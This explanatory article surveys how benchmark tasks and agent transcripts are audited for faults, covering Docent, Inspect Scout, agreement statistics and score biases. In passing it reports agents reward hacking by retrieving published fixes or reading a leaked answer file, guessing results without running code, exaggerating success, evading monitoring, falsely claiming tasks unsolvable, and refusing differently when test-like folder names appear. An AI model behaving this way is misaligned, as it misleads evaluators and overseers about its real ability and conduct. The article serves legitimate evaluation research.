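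The model should quote its evidence. Dubois and colleagues report that models sometimes describe things that clearly aren't in the transcript, and that asking for the relevant passage reduces these errors. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the transcript, and a reviewer can judge a quoted error message much faster than a whole run. Dubois and colleagues also recommend asking for an explanation before the verdict, giving examples that do and don't match, and clearly marking where the transcript begins and ends. In their first trial, the model sometimes continued the agent's task instead of judging it.

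The next step is to group the answers. In the original version of Docent, Transluce's transcript-analysis tool, one language model proposes groups, a smaller model assigns each answer to a group, and the software then adjusts the groups so that they overlap little and leave few answers out. If 300 flagged transcripts fall into six groups, such as "no internet access" or "image library missing", a reviewer can confirm each cause from a few examples, and one repair may fix dozens of runs.

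Reviewers then check a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest hiding the model's answers from the people who label the sample. If the errors show that the question was unclear, the auditor rewrites it and runs it again, starting with a handful of transcripts. The rewritten question needs a fresh sample, since it will do well on the cases that prompted the changes. Dubois and colleagues also recommend repeating the check whenever the model changes.

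### Docent: changing the environment and running again

Transluce, a research group that studies AI systems, released Docent in March 2025. Its distinctive feature is saving the state of the agent's machine during a run. An auditor can change something, such as a tool's output or the agent's code, and resume from that point to see whether the outcome changes.

Meng and colleagues tested Docent on InterCode, a set of beginner-level security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o attempted 79 tasks five times each and passed 68.6% of the 395 runs. Docent found runs in which the agent called software that wasn't installed or tried to use the internet from a machine without access. After Meng and colleagues turned on network access and installed 14 packages, the score rose to 78%, or about 37 more passes. They credit the packages in their summary, but they made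 both changes at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

Eleven tasks still had no passes. Meng and colleagues examined them by hand and found that four were broken. One had a wrong stored answer, and another asked for the owner of an internet address that had changed hands since the task was written. The other two required the agent to look at an image, which the harness didn't allow. GPT-4o solved five of the remaining seven after hints or small corrections to its work, so those five were sound but difficult for the model. The automated search was therefore most useful for faults that affected many runs, while people had to find those specific to one task.

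Docent also found a fault in a copy of Cybench, a harder set of security tasks. Someone adapting the benchmark to a different harness had accidentally left one answer in a file that the agent could read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the task by reading the file and failed all ten attempts after Meng and colleagues removed the answer. The original benchmark did not have this fault, so an audit of its files would not have found it.

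In a third benchmark, AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, some tools referred to files that didn't exist, and the resulting error message included a folder name with the words "benchmark" and "harmful". Claude refused a request to plagiarise a story after seeing the message, but complied when Meng and colleagues shortened the folder name.

Meng and colleagues warn that Docent's summaries often contain false positives, and they don't report precision or recall. Later versions make the results easier to check. Reports from Transluce's *Docent Agent* cite the runs behind each claim, and *A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior* describes a system that traces every result to the calculation that produced it. In a demonstration, Transluce took about 15 minutes to find agents cheating on SWE-rebench, a set of recent GitHub fixes. People would still need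 to check a sample to estimate how common the cheating is.

### Inspect Scout: a library of scanners

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed Inspect Scout with Meridian Labs as an addition to Inspect, its software for running evaluations. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes it as a tool for applying scanners to thousands of transcripts in parallel. A scanner is a small program that takes part or all of a transcript and returns a result, such as yes or no, a category or a count. Some scanners search for text patterns, and others ask a language model a question. An auditor can run both kinds on the same transcripts and read the cases where they disagree. Scout also compares a scanner's results with human labels.

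Dubois and colleagues demonstrate Scout on 1,247 transcripts from four models and 15 security challenges. They first asked whether they could trust an unexpectedly low score, and their search led them to refusals rather than environment faults. Their scanner detected refusals with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998 out of 1 on 400 labelled samples. But one of the researchers supplied the labels, and refusals are relatively easy to recognise. The researchers report no similar test for environment faults, where a judge has to work out why something failed.

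The refusal study began preparing its transcripts by removing incomplete runs, which is reasonable for studying refusals but would be risky in a search for environment faults. A machine that crashes or runs out of memory often leaves an incomplete run, so an auditor should keep those runs and count them by task.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: comparing failed and successful runs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares agents across benchmarks in one system. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They used Docent, with GPT-5 as the judge, to search 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks, and found a serious fault in the harness for one of them, the airline tasks of TAU-bench. The harness gave the agent a file of worked examples before it started, and the file contained tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues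 had to discard the results of these runs, which had cost about $1,000.

For the remaining 1,634 transcripts, the researchers wrote a separate definition of an "environmental barrier" for each benchmark and compared how often such barriers appeared in failed and successful runs.

| Benchmark | What counted as a barrier | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (questions that require web searches) | The run ended without an answer, and neither the step limit nor the agent's repeated clicks explained it | 56% | 2% |
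| SciCode | A missing package, rate limit or similar obstacle that the agent couldn't get past | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | A software conflict or similar obstacle that the agent couldn't get past | 40% | 11% |

These figures don't mean that the environment caused about half of all failures. The large gap on AssistantBench comes mostly from the definition, because a run without an answer can hardly succeed. On SciCode, a run counted as successful if it passed any part of its task, so it may still have met a real barrier in another part. On CORE-Bench, 11% of successful runs were flagged as having a barrier that the agent couldn't get past. Some of those flags are probably false, although Kapoor and colleagues also found agents on this benchmark guessing results without running the code.

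Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether an agent would have succeeded without the barrier. To find out, they would have had to replay each run with the problem fixed, which they couldn't afford. Meng and colleagues did something similar on InterCode, so the 9.4-point rise they found is better evidence of harm from the environment than a count of flags.

Human reviewers checked other kinds of flags, but not the barrier flags. They confirmed 87% of 49 flags for ignored instructions on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 similar flags on TAU-bench, and all 31 flags for runs in which a CORE-Bench agent had verified its work. They didn't estimate recall, because finding what a model missed in transcripts this long is much harder than checking its flags.

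### Why most flags for a rare fault are false

The precision figures above are for common behaviours. For example, the judge flagged ignored instructions in 67% of failed AssistantBench runs. A specific fault, such as an answer left in a readable file, may affect very few runs, and the same judge's precision would then be much lower.

Suppose a fault affects 1% of 10,000 transcripts, and a scanner flags 90% of the affected transcripts and 5% of the others. It flags 90 of the 100 affected transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 unaffected ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, a precision of 15%. If the fault affected 40% of transcripts, the same scanner's precision would be 92%.

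Rates near 1% do occur in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents seriously exaggerated their success in 1.8% of the coding sessions studied and evaded monitoring in 1.9%. If a scanner had the error rates above, only a quarter of its flags for either behaviour would be correct.

Repeated runs can help, because a fault in a task's environment tends to appear in all of the task's runs. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts are ten runs each of 1,000 tasks, and the fault affects every run of ten tasks. The auditor flags a task only if the scanner flags at least three of its ten transcripts. All ten faulty tasks will almost certainly be flagged. If the scanner's errors are independent, a sound task has a 1.15% chance of being flagged, which gives about 11 false flags among the 990 sound tasks and raises precision to 47%.

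But errors on the same task aren't independent. All ten transcripts come from the same environment, so a harmless warning that misleads the scanner once is likely to mislead it every time. Suppose misleading messages cause the scanner to flag every run of 4% of the sound tasks, and it wrongly flags about 1% of the other sound transcripts. The overall false-flag rate is still about 5%.

| Flagged transcripts required, out of ten | Precision if errors are independent | Precision if most false flags fall on 4% of sound tasks |
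|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 7% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 47% | 20% |
| 4 | 91% | 20% |

The auditor can make the flags reliable by raising the threshold if errors are independent, but precision stays at about 20% if errors are shared, because the 40 or so misleading tasks pass any threshold that the faulty tasks pass. Grouping the quoted evidence works better for shared errors. If all the misleading tasks print the same warning, a reviewer can read it once and dismiss them together.

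Higher thresholds also miss more intermittent faults. If a website fails in only one run out of five, a task that depends on it has just a 38% chance of being flagged in at least three of ten runs.

### Cursor's audit of successful runs

A faulty environment can also help an agent pass. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, published an audit of such passes in June 2026. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain explains that an agent with access to the internet or the project's full history may find the published fix for a SWE-Bench Pro task instead of working one out.

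Cursor built an auditor agent that read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 running at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the problem statement and the full transcript but not whether the run had passed, so it could not use the outcome as a clue. It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Jain reports no human check of these judgments.

Cursor then tested the effect by hiding the later project history, blocking most internet access and running the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These results don't depend on the auditor's judgment, so they are stronger evidence than the 63%, although Jain notes that the size of the drop varies with the prompt. Telling the model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the fix.

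Opus 4.8 probably didn't need the fix for about three-quarters of the tasks it passed after retrieving one. If the 731 transcripts were one run of each task, the model passed about 637 tasks and retrieved the fix in about 401 of those. With the restrictions, it passed about 103 fewer, so it could probably have solved the other 298 or so without looking up the fix.

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions. Without them, it had just as much access but apparently made little use of it. An auditor who had tested the environment only with Opus 4.6 would have had no reason to change it, so auditors need to repeat the search with each new model. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later project history from their environments, but Cursor had used older copies.

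### Transcripts that mislead or leave out the fault

Long transcripts are hard for a model to judge. If a transcript doesn't fit into the model's input, the software has to cut it, and the evidence of a fault may be in the part it removes. Dubois and colleagues point out that models are also worse at finding details in the middle of a long text. They recommend splitting long transcripts or giving the model only some messages, such as tool outputs.

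Splitting a transcript causes a different error, because a problem and its outcome may be in different pieces. If an agent fails to install a package at step 3 and succeeds at step 40, a model that sees only the first piece would report a missing package. Stopping the search at the first match can cause the same error. Dubois and colleagues decided against it for refusals because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. For environment faults, an auditor can first search small pieces for candidate errors, then give the model the rest of the run, or at least the following steps, to see whether the agent recovered.

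An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of a fault. When Dubois and colleagues checked their labels, they found that some models had given up early and claimed that the task was unsolvable or the machine was broken. They changed their definition to count this as an indirect refusal. That suits a study of refusals, but if the machine really is broken, a broken task gets counted as a refusal. Trusting the agent's claim when searching for environment faults would instead count some refusals as broken tasks. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs the tool output that the agent was reacting to, or a rerun of the failed command on a fresh copy of the machine. An agent can also blame the environment for a mistake in its own code, so even a real error message doesn't settle the cause.

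Some faults produce no error message. One of the tasks that Cursor reran involves a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a program for processing data files. The machine had a newer version of jq without the bug, so the agent couldn't reproduce it. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug, which pushed it towards looking for the fix. A filter for error messages would find nothing in that part of the transcript, because the expected error didn't occur. An auditor model could notice the fault only with the information that the bug should have appeared.

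Other faults happen outside the agent's view. Kapoor and colleagues explain that if a model provider limits the number of requests and the harness doesn't record the resulting error, the benchmark counts the missing answer as wrong. They also found that providers sometimes replace a model with a newer version under the same name, or vary its numerical precision between requests. A transcript may not show either change. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists whether the recorded evidence is sufficient among its open problems. Better questions won't help find these faults unless the harness also records failed requests, the model version that answered, and the state of the machine when the run ended.

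## How often do automated verdicts match human auditors?

Most precision figures for automated audits come from people checking what a model has already flagged. Having people and models judge the same tasks separately is a harder test. The largest such comparison appears to be OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, published in July 2026. Both reviews concluded that a large part of the benchmark is broken, but they differed on how much and on what was wrong.

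### Two reviews of the same 286 tasks

The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 programming tasks. OpenAI first ran an automated filter that examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways.

In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each task. They could read nearby code in the task's repository, run the tests and look at how models usually failed. The agents made several independent passes over each task, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five experienced software engineers judged each task. They first formed an opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, and could then consult the filter's analysis and the transcripts before choosing a label and a severity.

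| | Agents, then a researcher | Five engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Tasks whose main fault was lenient tests, as a share of all 731 | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Both columns mix automated and human judgment. A person made the final decision on the 200, and the engineers behind the 249 could read a model's analysis first, which probably brought the two totals closer together. Both groups saw only flagged tasks, so neither review can show what the filter missed among the other 445. OpenAI also doesn't mention mixing in sound tasks as a control, so an engineer who expected every task to be defective had nothing to correct that expectation.

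OpenAI concludes that the agents labelled conservatively. The gap may also exist because the agents could search the repository, and OpenAI notes that nearby code often clarifies an instruction that looks ambiguous. The engineers began with the problem statement, tests and reference solution, so they may have counted some missing details as defects even though the repository would have supplied them.

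Agents can pass tasks that this audit counts as broken. The engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, leaving 482. The best models passed 80.3% of the 731, or about 587, so each must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lenient tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of those passes came on tasks whose main fault was something else, such as strict tests. On those tasks, the model may have guessed a detail that the tests required but the task didn't state, remembered it, or looked up the published fix, which Cursor's audit of the same benchmark suggests many agents do.

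### Disagreements about the kind of defect

OpenAI sorted the defects into four categories: tests that are too strict, instructions that omit something the tests require, lenient tests, and misleading instructions. The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. Engineers were more likely to assign a task to several categories, which makes overlap more likely.

Part of the remaining 26% may come from different labels for the same fault, since reviewers can blame an unstated requirement on either the test or the instruction. In its earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI called tests that check unrequested behaviour "wide tests", but it now classifies the same fault as an underspecified prompt.

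The gap on lenient tests is harder to explain this way, because the 9.4% figure includes only tasks where lenient tests were the engineers' most common label. That is about 69 tasks, compared with about 30 for the agents. One cause may be that the agents were instructed to investigate models' common failures, whereas lenient tests let incorrect solutions pass. Engineers who compared the tests with the problem statement could notice a missing check without seeing a failure.

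People who read tests may also undercount the lenient ones. Zhang and colleagues submitted incomplete patches to DeepSWE's hand-written graders, and the patches got full marks on about a third of the tasks. This suggests that submitting wrong work can reveal gaps that people miss when reading the tests.

### Agreement beyond chance

A percentage of agreement can look high even when an auditor is useless. If 5 of 100 tasks are broken, an auditor that calls every task sound agrees with a perfect human reviewer on 95 of them. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two auditors would reach by chance:

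κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed share of tasks on which the two auditors agree, and p_e is the share expected if each gave its verdicts at random, with the same frequencies as its actual verdicts. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. The auditor that calls every task sound gets a κ of 0.

The automated auditors SPICE and PAIChecker provide a real example. SPICE uses a language model to rate tasks on the scales that OpenAI's annotators used for SWE-bench Verified. PAIChecker looks for tasks whose pull request doesn't match the issue it should fix. *PAIChecker* (2026) reports the overlap on 644 tasks that both tools examined, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

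| | PAIChecker flags | PAIChecker doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE flags | 78 | 65 | 143 |
| SPICE doesn't flag | 203 | 298 | 501 |
| Total | 281 | 363 | 644 |

Both tools flagged 78 tasks and both passed over 298, so they agree on 376 tasks, or 58%. If they had flagged at random, both would have flagged about 62 tasks and both would have passed over about 282, for an expected agreement of 54%. κ is therefore (0.584 − 0.535)/(1 − 0.535), or 0.10. The tools look for different faults, so a low κ doesn't mean that either is wrong. But a reviewer would read a very different set of tasks depending on which tool they used.

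κ also depends on how common defects are. Two auditors who agree on 90 of 100 tasks have a κ of 0.80 if each calls 50 tasks broken, but only 0.44 if each calls 10 broken.

OpenAI doesn't publish how many of the 286 tasks its two reviews agreed on, but the totals limit the possible range. At best, all 200 tasks that the agents' review found broken are among the 249 that the engineers found broken, so the reviews agree on 237 tasks (83%) and κ is 0.51. At worst, only 163 tasks are found broken by both reviews and none are found sound by both, which gives 57% agreement and a κ of −0.22.

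How precisely κ can be estimated depends on what OpenAI means by "flagged". Its post says that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, yet the engineers' total of broken tasks leaves out 37 of the 286 that the filter flagged. This may be because OpenAI also uses "flagged" for the 200 tasks that the agents' review judged broken. If it means the 200 here, the engineers probably counted all of them as broken, and κ is close to 0.51. If it means the 286, the engineers' total must follow a stricter rule than the most common label, such as a minimum severity, and κ could be anywhere between the limits.

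The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the κ of 0.51 is right, adding the 445 unflagged tasks as cases where both reviews found nothing wrong would raise agreement to 93% and κ to 0.84, even though neither review covered those tasks.

### How often people disagree with each other

Human reviewers also disagree with each other, so a model that matched one reviewer perfectly would still differ from another. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang had people judge whether coding agents had failed because of their own limitations or a defect in the task. Agreement between the annotators was very high (κ = 0.929).

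Crowd workers agreed less in *Skill-Use* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow written procedures. Five workers read transcripts and marked whether each run met the items on a marking guide. Pairs of workers agreed on 86 of 100 items, but κ was only 0.65, which implies that they would have agreed on about 60 by chance. The table adds two audits of question-and-answer benchmarks. All the values are on the same scale as κ, but they don't all use the same formula.

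| Audit | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Why a coding agent failed | 0.93 |
| Gema and colleagues | Errors in MMLU questions, by subject | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| *Skill-Use* | Whether a run met each item on a marking guide | 0.65 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Faults in questions about short passages | 0.34 |

OpenAI doesn't report how often its five engineers agreed with each other before they escalated the difficult cases, so the difference of 49 tasks between the agents and the engineers is hard to interpret. Two panels of engineers might have differed by almost as much.

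A panel can be reliable even when its members often disagree. Suppose half of the tasks are broken and each engineer independently judges 80% of tasks correctly. Two engineers then agree on only 68% of tasks, a κ of 0.36, but a majority vote of five engineers is right 94% of the time. Majority voting doesn't help when the engineers all make the same mistake.

People can also agree that a task is broken but disagree about how to fix it. The language model developer Z.ai had corrected 11 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks whose instructions and tests conflicted before Buchanan and colleagues did their own audit. Buchanan and colleagues repaired the same 11 tasks but adopted Z.ai's solution for only four. Z.ai usually changed the instruction to state what the test checks. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because stating what the test expects gives the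 agent part of the answer.

### How close models come to people

Hu and colleagues also tested an automated judge, AutoTriage, against their human labels. They tried three models, each with text only, read-only file access, or a sandbox for running code. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, reached a κ of 0.833 with the human labels, about 0.1 below the agreement among the annotators. Being able to run code helped some models more than others.

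A model's agreement with people can depend on what it is judging. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) notes that SPICE matched the majority label of OpenAI's annotators on 87.3% of 110 tasks when it rated how clear the issue was, but on 68.5% when it rated the tests. Judging tests is probably harder than noticing that an issue is vague, because it requires imagining correct solutions that nobody has written yet.

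Agreement is also higher when reviewers can see the model's verdict. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which translates an agent benchmark into other languages, used an automatic process to attribute failed runs to the translation, the grader or the agent. Fluent speakers then confirmed or rejected each verdict, or marked it as undecidable. They agreed with 92.9% of the verdicts on tasks that an agent failed consistently and 88.1% of those on tasks with mixed results. The rate for Japanese was only 68%, because reviewers attributed several failures to the translation that the process had attributed to the agent. The reviewers saw the final answer but not the transcript, so they may have accepted some verdicts that they would have rejected after reading it.

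Models often agree with each other too, but that is weaker evidence that their verdicts are right. When Buchanan and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex audit the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the two agreed on the main defect category, including "no defect", with a κ of 0.80. Three cheaper models only had to decide whether to flag each task. One pair agreed on 79 of the 89 tasks (κ = 0.77), and the other two pairs on 69 each (κ = 0.55). The cheaper models agreed much less about which tasks had drifted since release (κ between 0.21 and 0.41), so Buchanan and colleagues detect drift by rerunning the reference solution instead of relying on a model's opinion.

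Human reviewers of Harbor-Index also read the tasks that the automated auditor had not flagged, so we can estimate κ between the auditor and the reviewers. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the auditor's 14 flags and found three defects it had missed. If those defects were in three separate tasks and the other 17 unflagged tasks were sound, the auditor and reviewers agreed on 29 of 34 tasks (85%), with a κ of 0.70.

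### The right task for the wrong reason

All these calculations count a flag as correct if the task is broken. But an auditor may flag a broken task because of a harmless detail and miss the real fault, and then its report won't help anyone repair the task. In the Harbor-Index check, the reviewers also found two bugs in shared grading code that the auditor had missed. These bugs affected 13 tasks, some of which the auditor had flagged for other reasons.

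Park's *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, a paper from a workshop at ICML 2026, tests whether LLM auditors find known defects in benchmark tasks. Its test set, Task Verification Bench, uses defects that benchmark authors acknowledged when they released corrected versions. An auditor receives the uncorrected task and gets credit only if it identifies the acknowledged defect. GPT-5.4, running in Codex, found 35% to 60% of the defects across three sets of tasks, one from SWE-bench and two from Terminal-Bench. Counting any flag on a defective task as a success would have overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points.

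That range fits other results. The best single model that Tu and colleagues tested on BIXBench exactly matched 54% of the experts' issues. Recall figures calculated without checking the cause are less trustworthy, because an auditor can raise them by flagging more tasks.

A finding may be correct even if it isn't on a list of maintainers' repairs. An auditor may also be able to look up the corrections. Buchanan and colleagues turned off web search when they measured their auditors, to keep them from finding the answers in public bug reports.

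### An independent audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

For a small audit in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instruction, files, reference solution and tests of each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task and asked it to rate the test coverage from 1 to 5. The benchmark's creators had already spent an average of three hours reviewing each task.

Claude gave 14 tasks a rating of 3 and one task a rating of 2. The blogger then checked these 15 by hand, confirmed 10, judged two to be false alarms, and left three undecided for lack of expertise. The confirmed tasks are 83% of the 12 decided, but the share for all 15 could be between 67% and 87%, depending on the undecided three. The blogger was the only judge, saw Claude's complaints first, and held a fellowship at Fulcrum, a company that builds an auditing system, as the post discloses. The blogger considered tasks rated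 4 or 5 "generally fine" but gave no count of missed defects.

The repairs that Buchanan and colleagues released later in Terminal-Bench 2.1 offer a second opinion on three of the tasks:

| Task | Claude's complaint | The blogger's verdict | In Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fix-git` | The agent can see the finished files and copy them, without merging the lost changes | Real defect | Repaired (environment and tests) |
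| `regex-log` | The reference solution accepts some IP addresses that the instruction rules out, and no test covers them | Real defect | Not among the repaired tasks |
| `extract-moves-from-video` | The tests require only 90% accuracy | False alarm, because the instruction states the 90% threshold | Repaired, because the task had drifted |

Park's stricter count is designed to catch cases like the last row. Claude's flag on `extract-moves-from-video` would be a hit if scored by task, because the task did need repair, but a miss if scored by cause, because the repair had nothing to do with the threshold. The `regex-log` row shows the opposite problem. A person confirmed the defect, but anyone who used the 28 repaired tasks as an answer key would count the flag as a false alarm.

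After `fix-git` was repaired, its pass rate across all the agents that Buchanan and colleagues ran fell only from 98.3% to 95.0%, so most agents were probably doing the merge properly even when they could have copied the files. Because the pass rate was so high, a search for tasks that agents fail would not have found this defect.

### Blaming the task or blaming the code

When a program fails during an audit, the auditor has to decide whether the benchmark or its own work is at fault. Models err in both directions. Park reports that when GPT-5.4 had access to the test harness, it tended to attribute problems to its own code rather than the benchmark. Gemini models mostly avoided this. Park concludes that the choice of model matters more than the audit's design, and that infrastructure faults still need human experts, while models can do much of the work on faults in the text.

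Hu and colleagues found the reverse error in weaker models, which too often attributed the agent's own mistakes to the task and gave plausible but made-up reasons. AutoTriage judges another agent's run, while GPT-5.4 was running its own code. A team may therefore miss defects if the same model attempts a task and audits it, or get too many false alarms if a weak model judges other agents' failures.

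When a task looks broken, the fault is often in the auditor's own code. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) tested its own evaluation software for SWE-bench by submitting the reference patches for 50 tasks. The software rejected 23 of them. The paper traced the failures to five causes, three of which were entirely in its own software. For example, the software passed an option to the test program that older versions don't accept. An auditor who had reported all 23 tasks as broken would have been wrong about many of them. Comparing results with the benchmark's official grader is an easy way to avoid this mistake.

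### Tasks that people had already cleared

Human verdicts are a poor standard for judging a model if people miss defects that the model detects. Aggarwal and Hu studied this problem for one defect, tests that reject correct solutions. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue text and the tests, and asked whether every fix by a competent developer who hadn't seen the tests would pass. They flagged a task only if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail.

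They measured accuracy on tasks that people had already labelled. The two models flagged 100 of 112 tasks with known strict tests (89%) and 4 of 94 tasks known to be sound (4%). GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught slightly more of the defective tasks but wrongly flagged 18% of the sound ones. The labelled tasks were clear cases. All three of OpenAI's 2024 annotators had objected to the tests in many of the defective tasks. All three had approved the sound tasks, and at least 90% of the leading agents had solved each one. The two models' verdicts agreed at κ = 0.82 on these tasks, but at only 0.61 on all of SWE-bench Verified and 0.62 on all of SWE-Bench Pro, so their accuracy on ordinary tasks is probably lower too. Running the same prompt twice changed the verdict on 6 of 138 tasks.

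The models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%), all of which had passed OpenAI's screening by three annotators. To check these flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the requirements that seemed unfair, then regraded 2,186 patches from leading agents that had failed only the hidden tests for the fix. With the looser requirements, 61% of these patches passed.

Looser tests also let in wrong patches. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed the original tests passed. Five tasks accounted for most of those passes, and in four of them the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct patches that the original tests had rejected. The experiment also isn't fully independent,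 because the model that loosened the tests was one of the two judges.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier, lower estimate that 5% to 10% of the same 500 tasks contain errors. If 10% of the tasks do, at most 50 of the models' 117 flags could be correct, a precision of 43%. But OpenAI's later audit of only the 138 hardest tasks found 75 whose tests demanded something the issue didn't ask for. If all 117 flags were also correct, at least 42 more tasks that three annotators had cleared would have strict tests.

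## What happens to scores when the tasks that current models fail are removed?

The quickest way to handle broken tasks found in an audit is to delete them and recalculate the scores. But deleting tasks that an agent failed always raises its score, even if the tasks were sound. Auditing only failures therefore inflates the score slightly even when every deleted task is broken, and more with each sound task deleted by mistake.

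### Four scores from the same runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 75 sound tasks, fails 10 sound tasks that are too hard for it, fails 10 broken tasks, and passes 5 tasks only because their tests are weak. The benchmark counts those 5 as successes, so the raw score is 80%.

| Audit | Tasks removed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80/100 = 80% |
| Failures only, no mistakes | 10 broken tasks that the agent failed | 80/90 = 88.9% |
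| Failures only, with mistakes | The same 10, plus 5 hard but sound tasks | 80/85 = 94.1% |
| Failures and passes, no mistakes | The same 10, plus 5 tasks with weak tests | 75/85 = 88.2% |

The last row is the agent's true success rate on sound tasks. The flawless audit of failures overstates it by only 0.7 points, because few passes were undeserved. The 5 mistaken removals raise the score much more, to 5.9 points above the true rate. If an auditor also checked passes and wrongly discarded 5 of the 85 sound tasks at random, the score would stay at about 88%, because most of the discarded tasks would be ones the agent had solved.

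A higher score after an audit is also no evidence that the audit was right. Removing 10 of the agent's 20 failures at random would give the same 88.9% as the flawless audit.

### Whose failures the auditor reads

Selecting tasks based on one model's failures also distorts comparisons with other models. Suppose agents A and B each pass 80 of 100 sound tasks, with 10 failures in common. The table shows the effect of selecting tasks by A's results alone. In the third row, an auditor wrongly removes 10 of the 20 tasks A failed, including 5 that B also failed.

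| Tasks in the benchmark | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Only the 20 that A failed | 0% | 50% |
| All except 10 of A's failures | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| All except A's 20 failures | 100% | 87.5% |

The two agents are equally good, but A scores more than 5 points higher after the audit. This bias can arise even if the audit makes no mistakes. If several tasks have an unstated requirement, each agent will guess the requirement correctly on some of them. An audit of A's failures removes the tasks where A guessed wrong but keeps those where A guessed right and B guessed wrong.

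OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified selected its 138 tasks based on o3's results alone. Deleting the 82 tasks with confirmed defects and ranking models on the rest would probably favour o3 and models with similar weaknesses.

### Keeping the tasks that a model fails

The second row of the table is an extreme form of adversarial filtering, in which researchers make a test harder by keeping the items that a chosen model gets wrong. Its effects on rankings are better documented than those of deleting failures. The best-known method is AFLite, which comes from *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of common-sense puzzles. It works in four steps:

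1. Train a language model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. The model then converts every other item into a list of numbers.
2. Split those items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels of the rest.
3. Score each item by how often the classifiers that had not trained on it predicted its label correctly.
4. Delete the most predictable items and repeat until few predictable ones remain.

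AFLite is designed to remove items that a model can answer from superficial clues. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied it to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while human accuracy stayed high.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested whether the choice of filtering model affects the results. They filtered four test sets with each of 18 language models and ranked all 18 on every filtered set. On MNLI, a test similar to SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gets about 33%. With scores so close together, a few correct answers could change a model's rank by several places.

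Models did especially badly on sets that they had filtered themselves. Nearly all fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. Phang and colleagues used different copies of each model for filtering and evaluation, but both copies started from the same pretrained model. So if an audit deletes one model's failures, other models built on the same base will probably benefit too.

Five crowd workers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and they agreed less on the items that survived filtering, especially when a strong model had done the filtering. This fits the idea behind triage, that items strong models fail are more likely to be faulty. But Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and an auditor who deleted them all would also lose the difficult ones.

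Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial filtering, which removes the items that a chosen model gets right. They argue that a new model can then top the leaderboard by making different errors from the filtering model instead of fewer, since the items on which it would make those errors are no longer in the test. Deleting the items a model fails penalises models whose errors are different. Bowman and Dahl also object that adversarial filtering can remove whole skills that the filtering model has mastered. Similarly, deleting failures can remove the skills that a model lacks, which are the ones a benchmark most needs to measure.

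### Auto Benchmark Audit's removals

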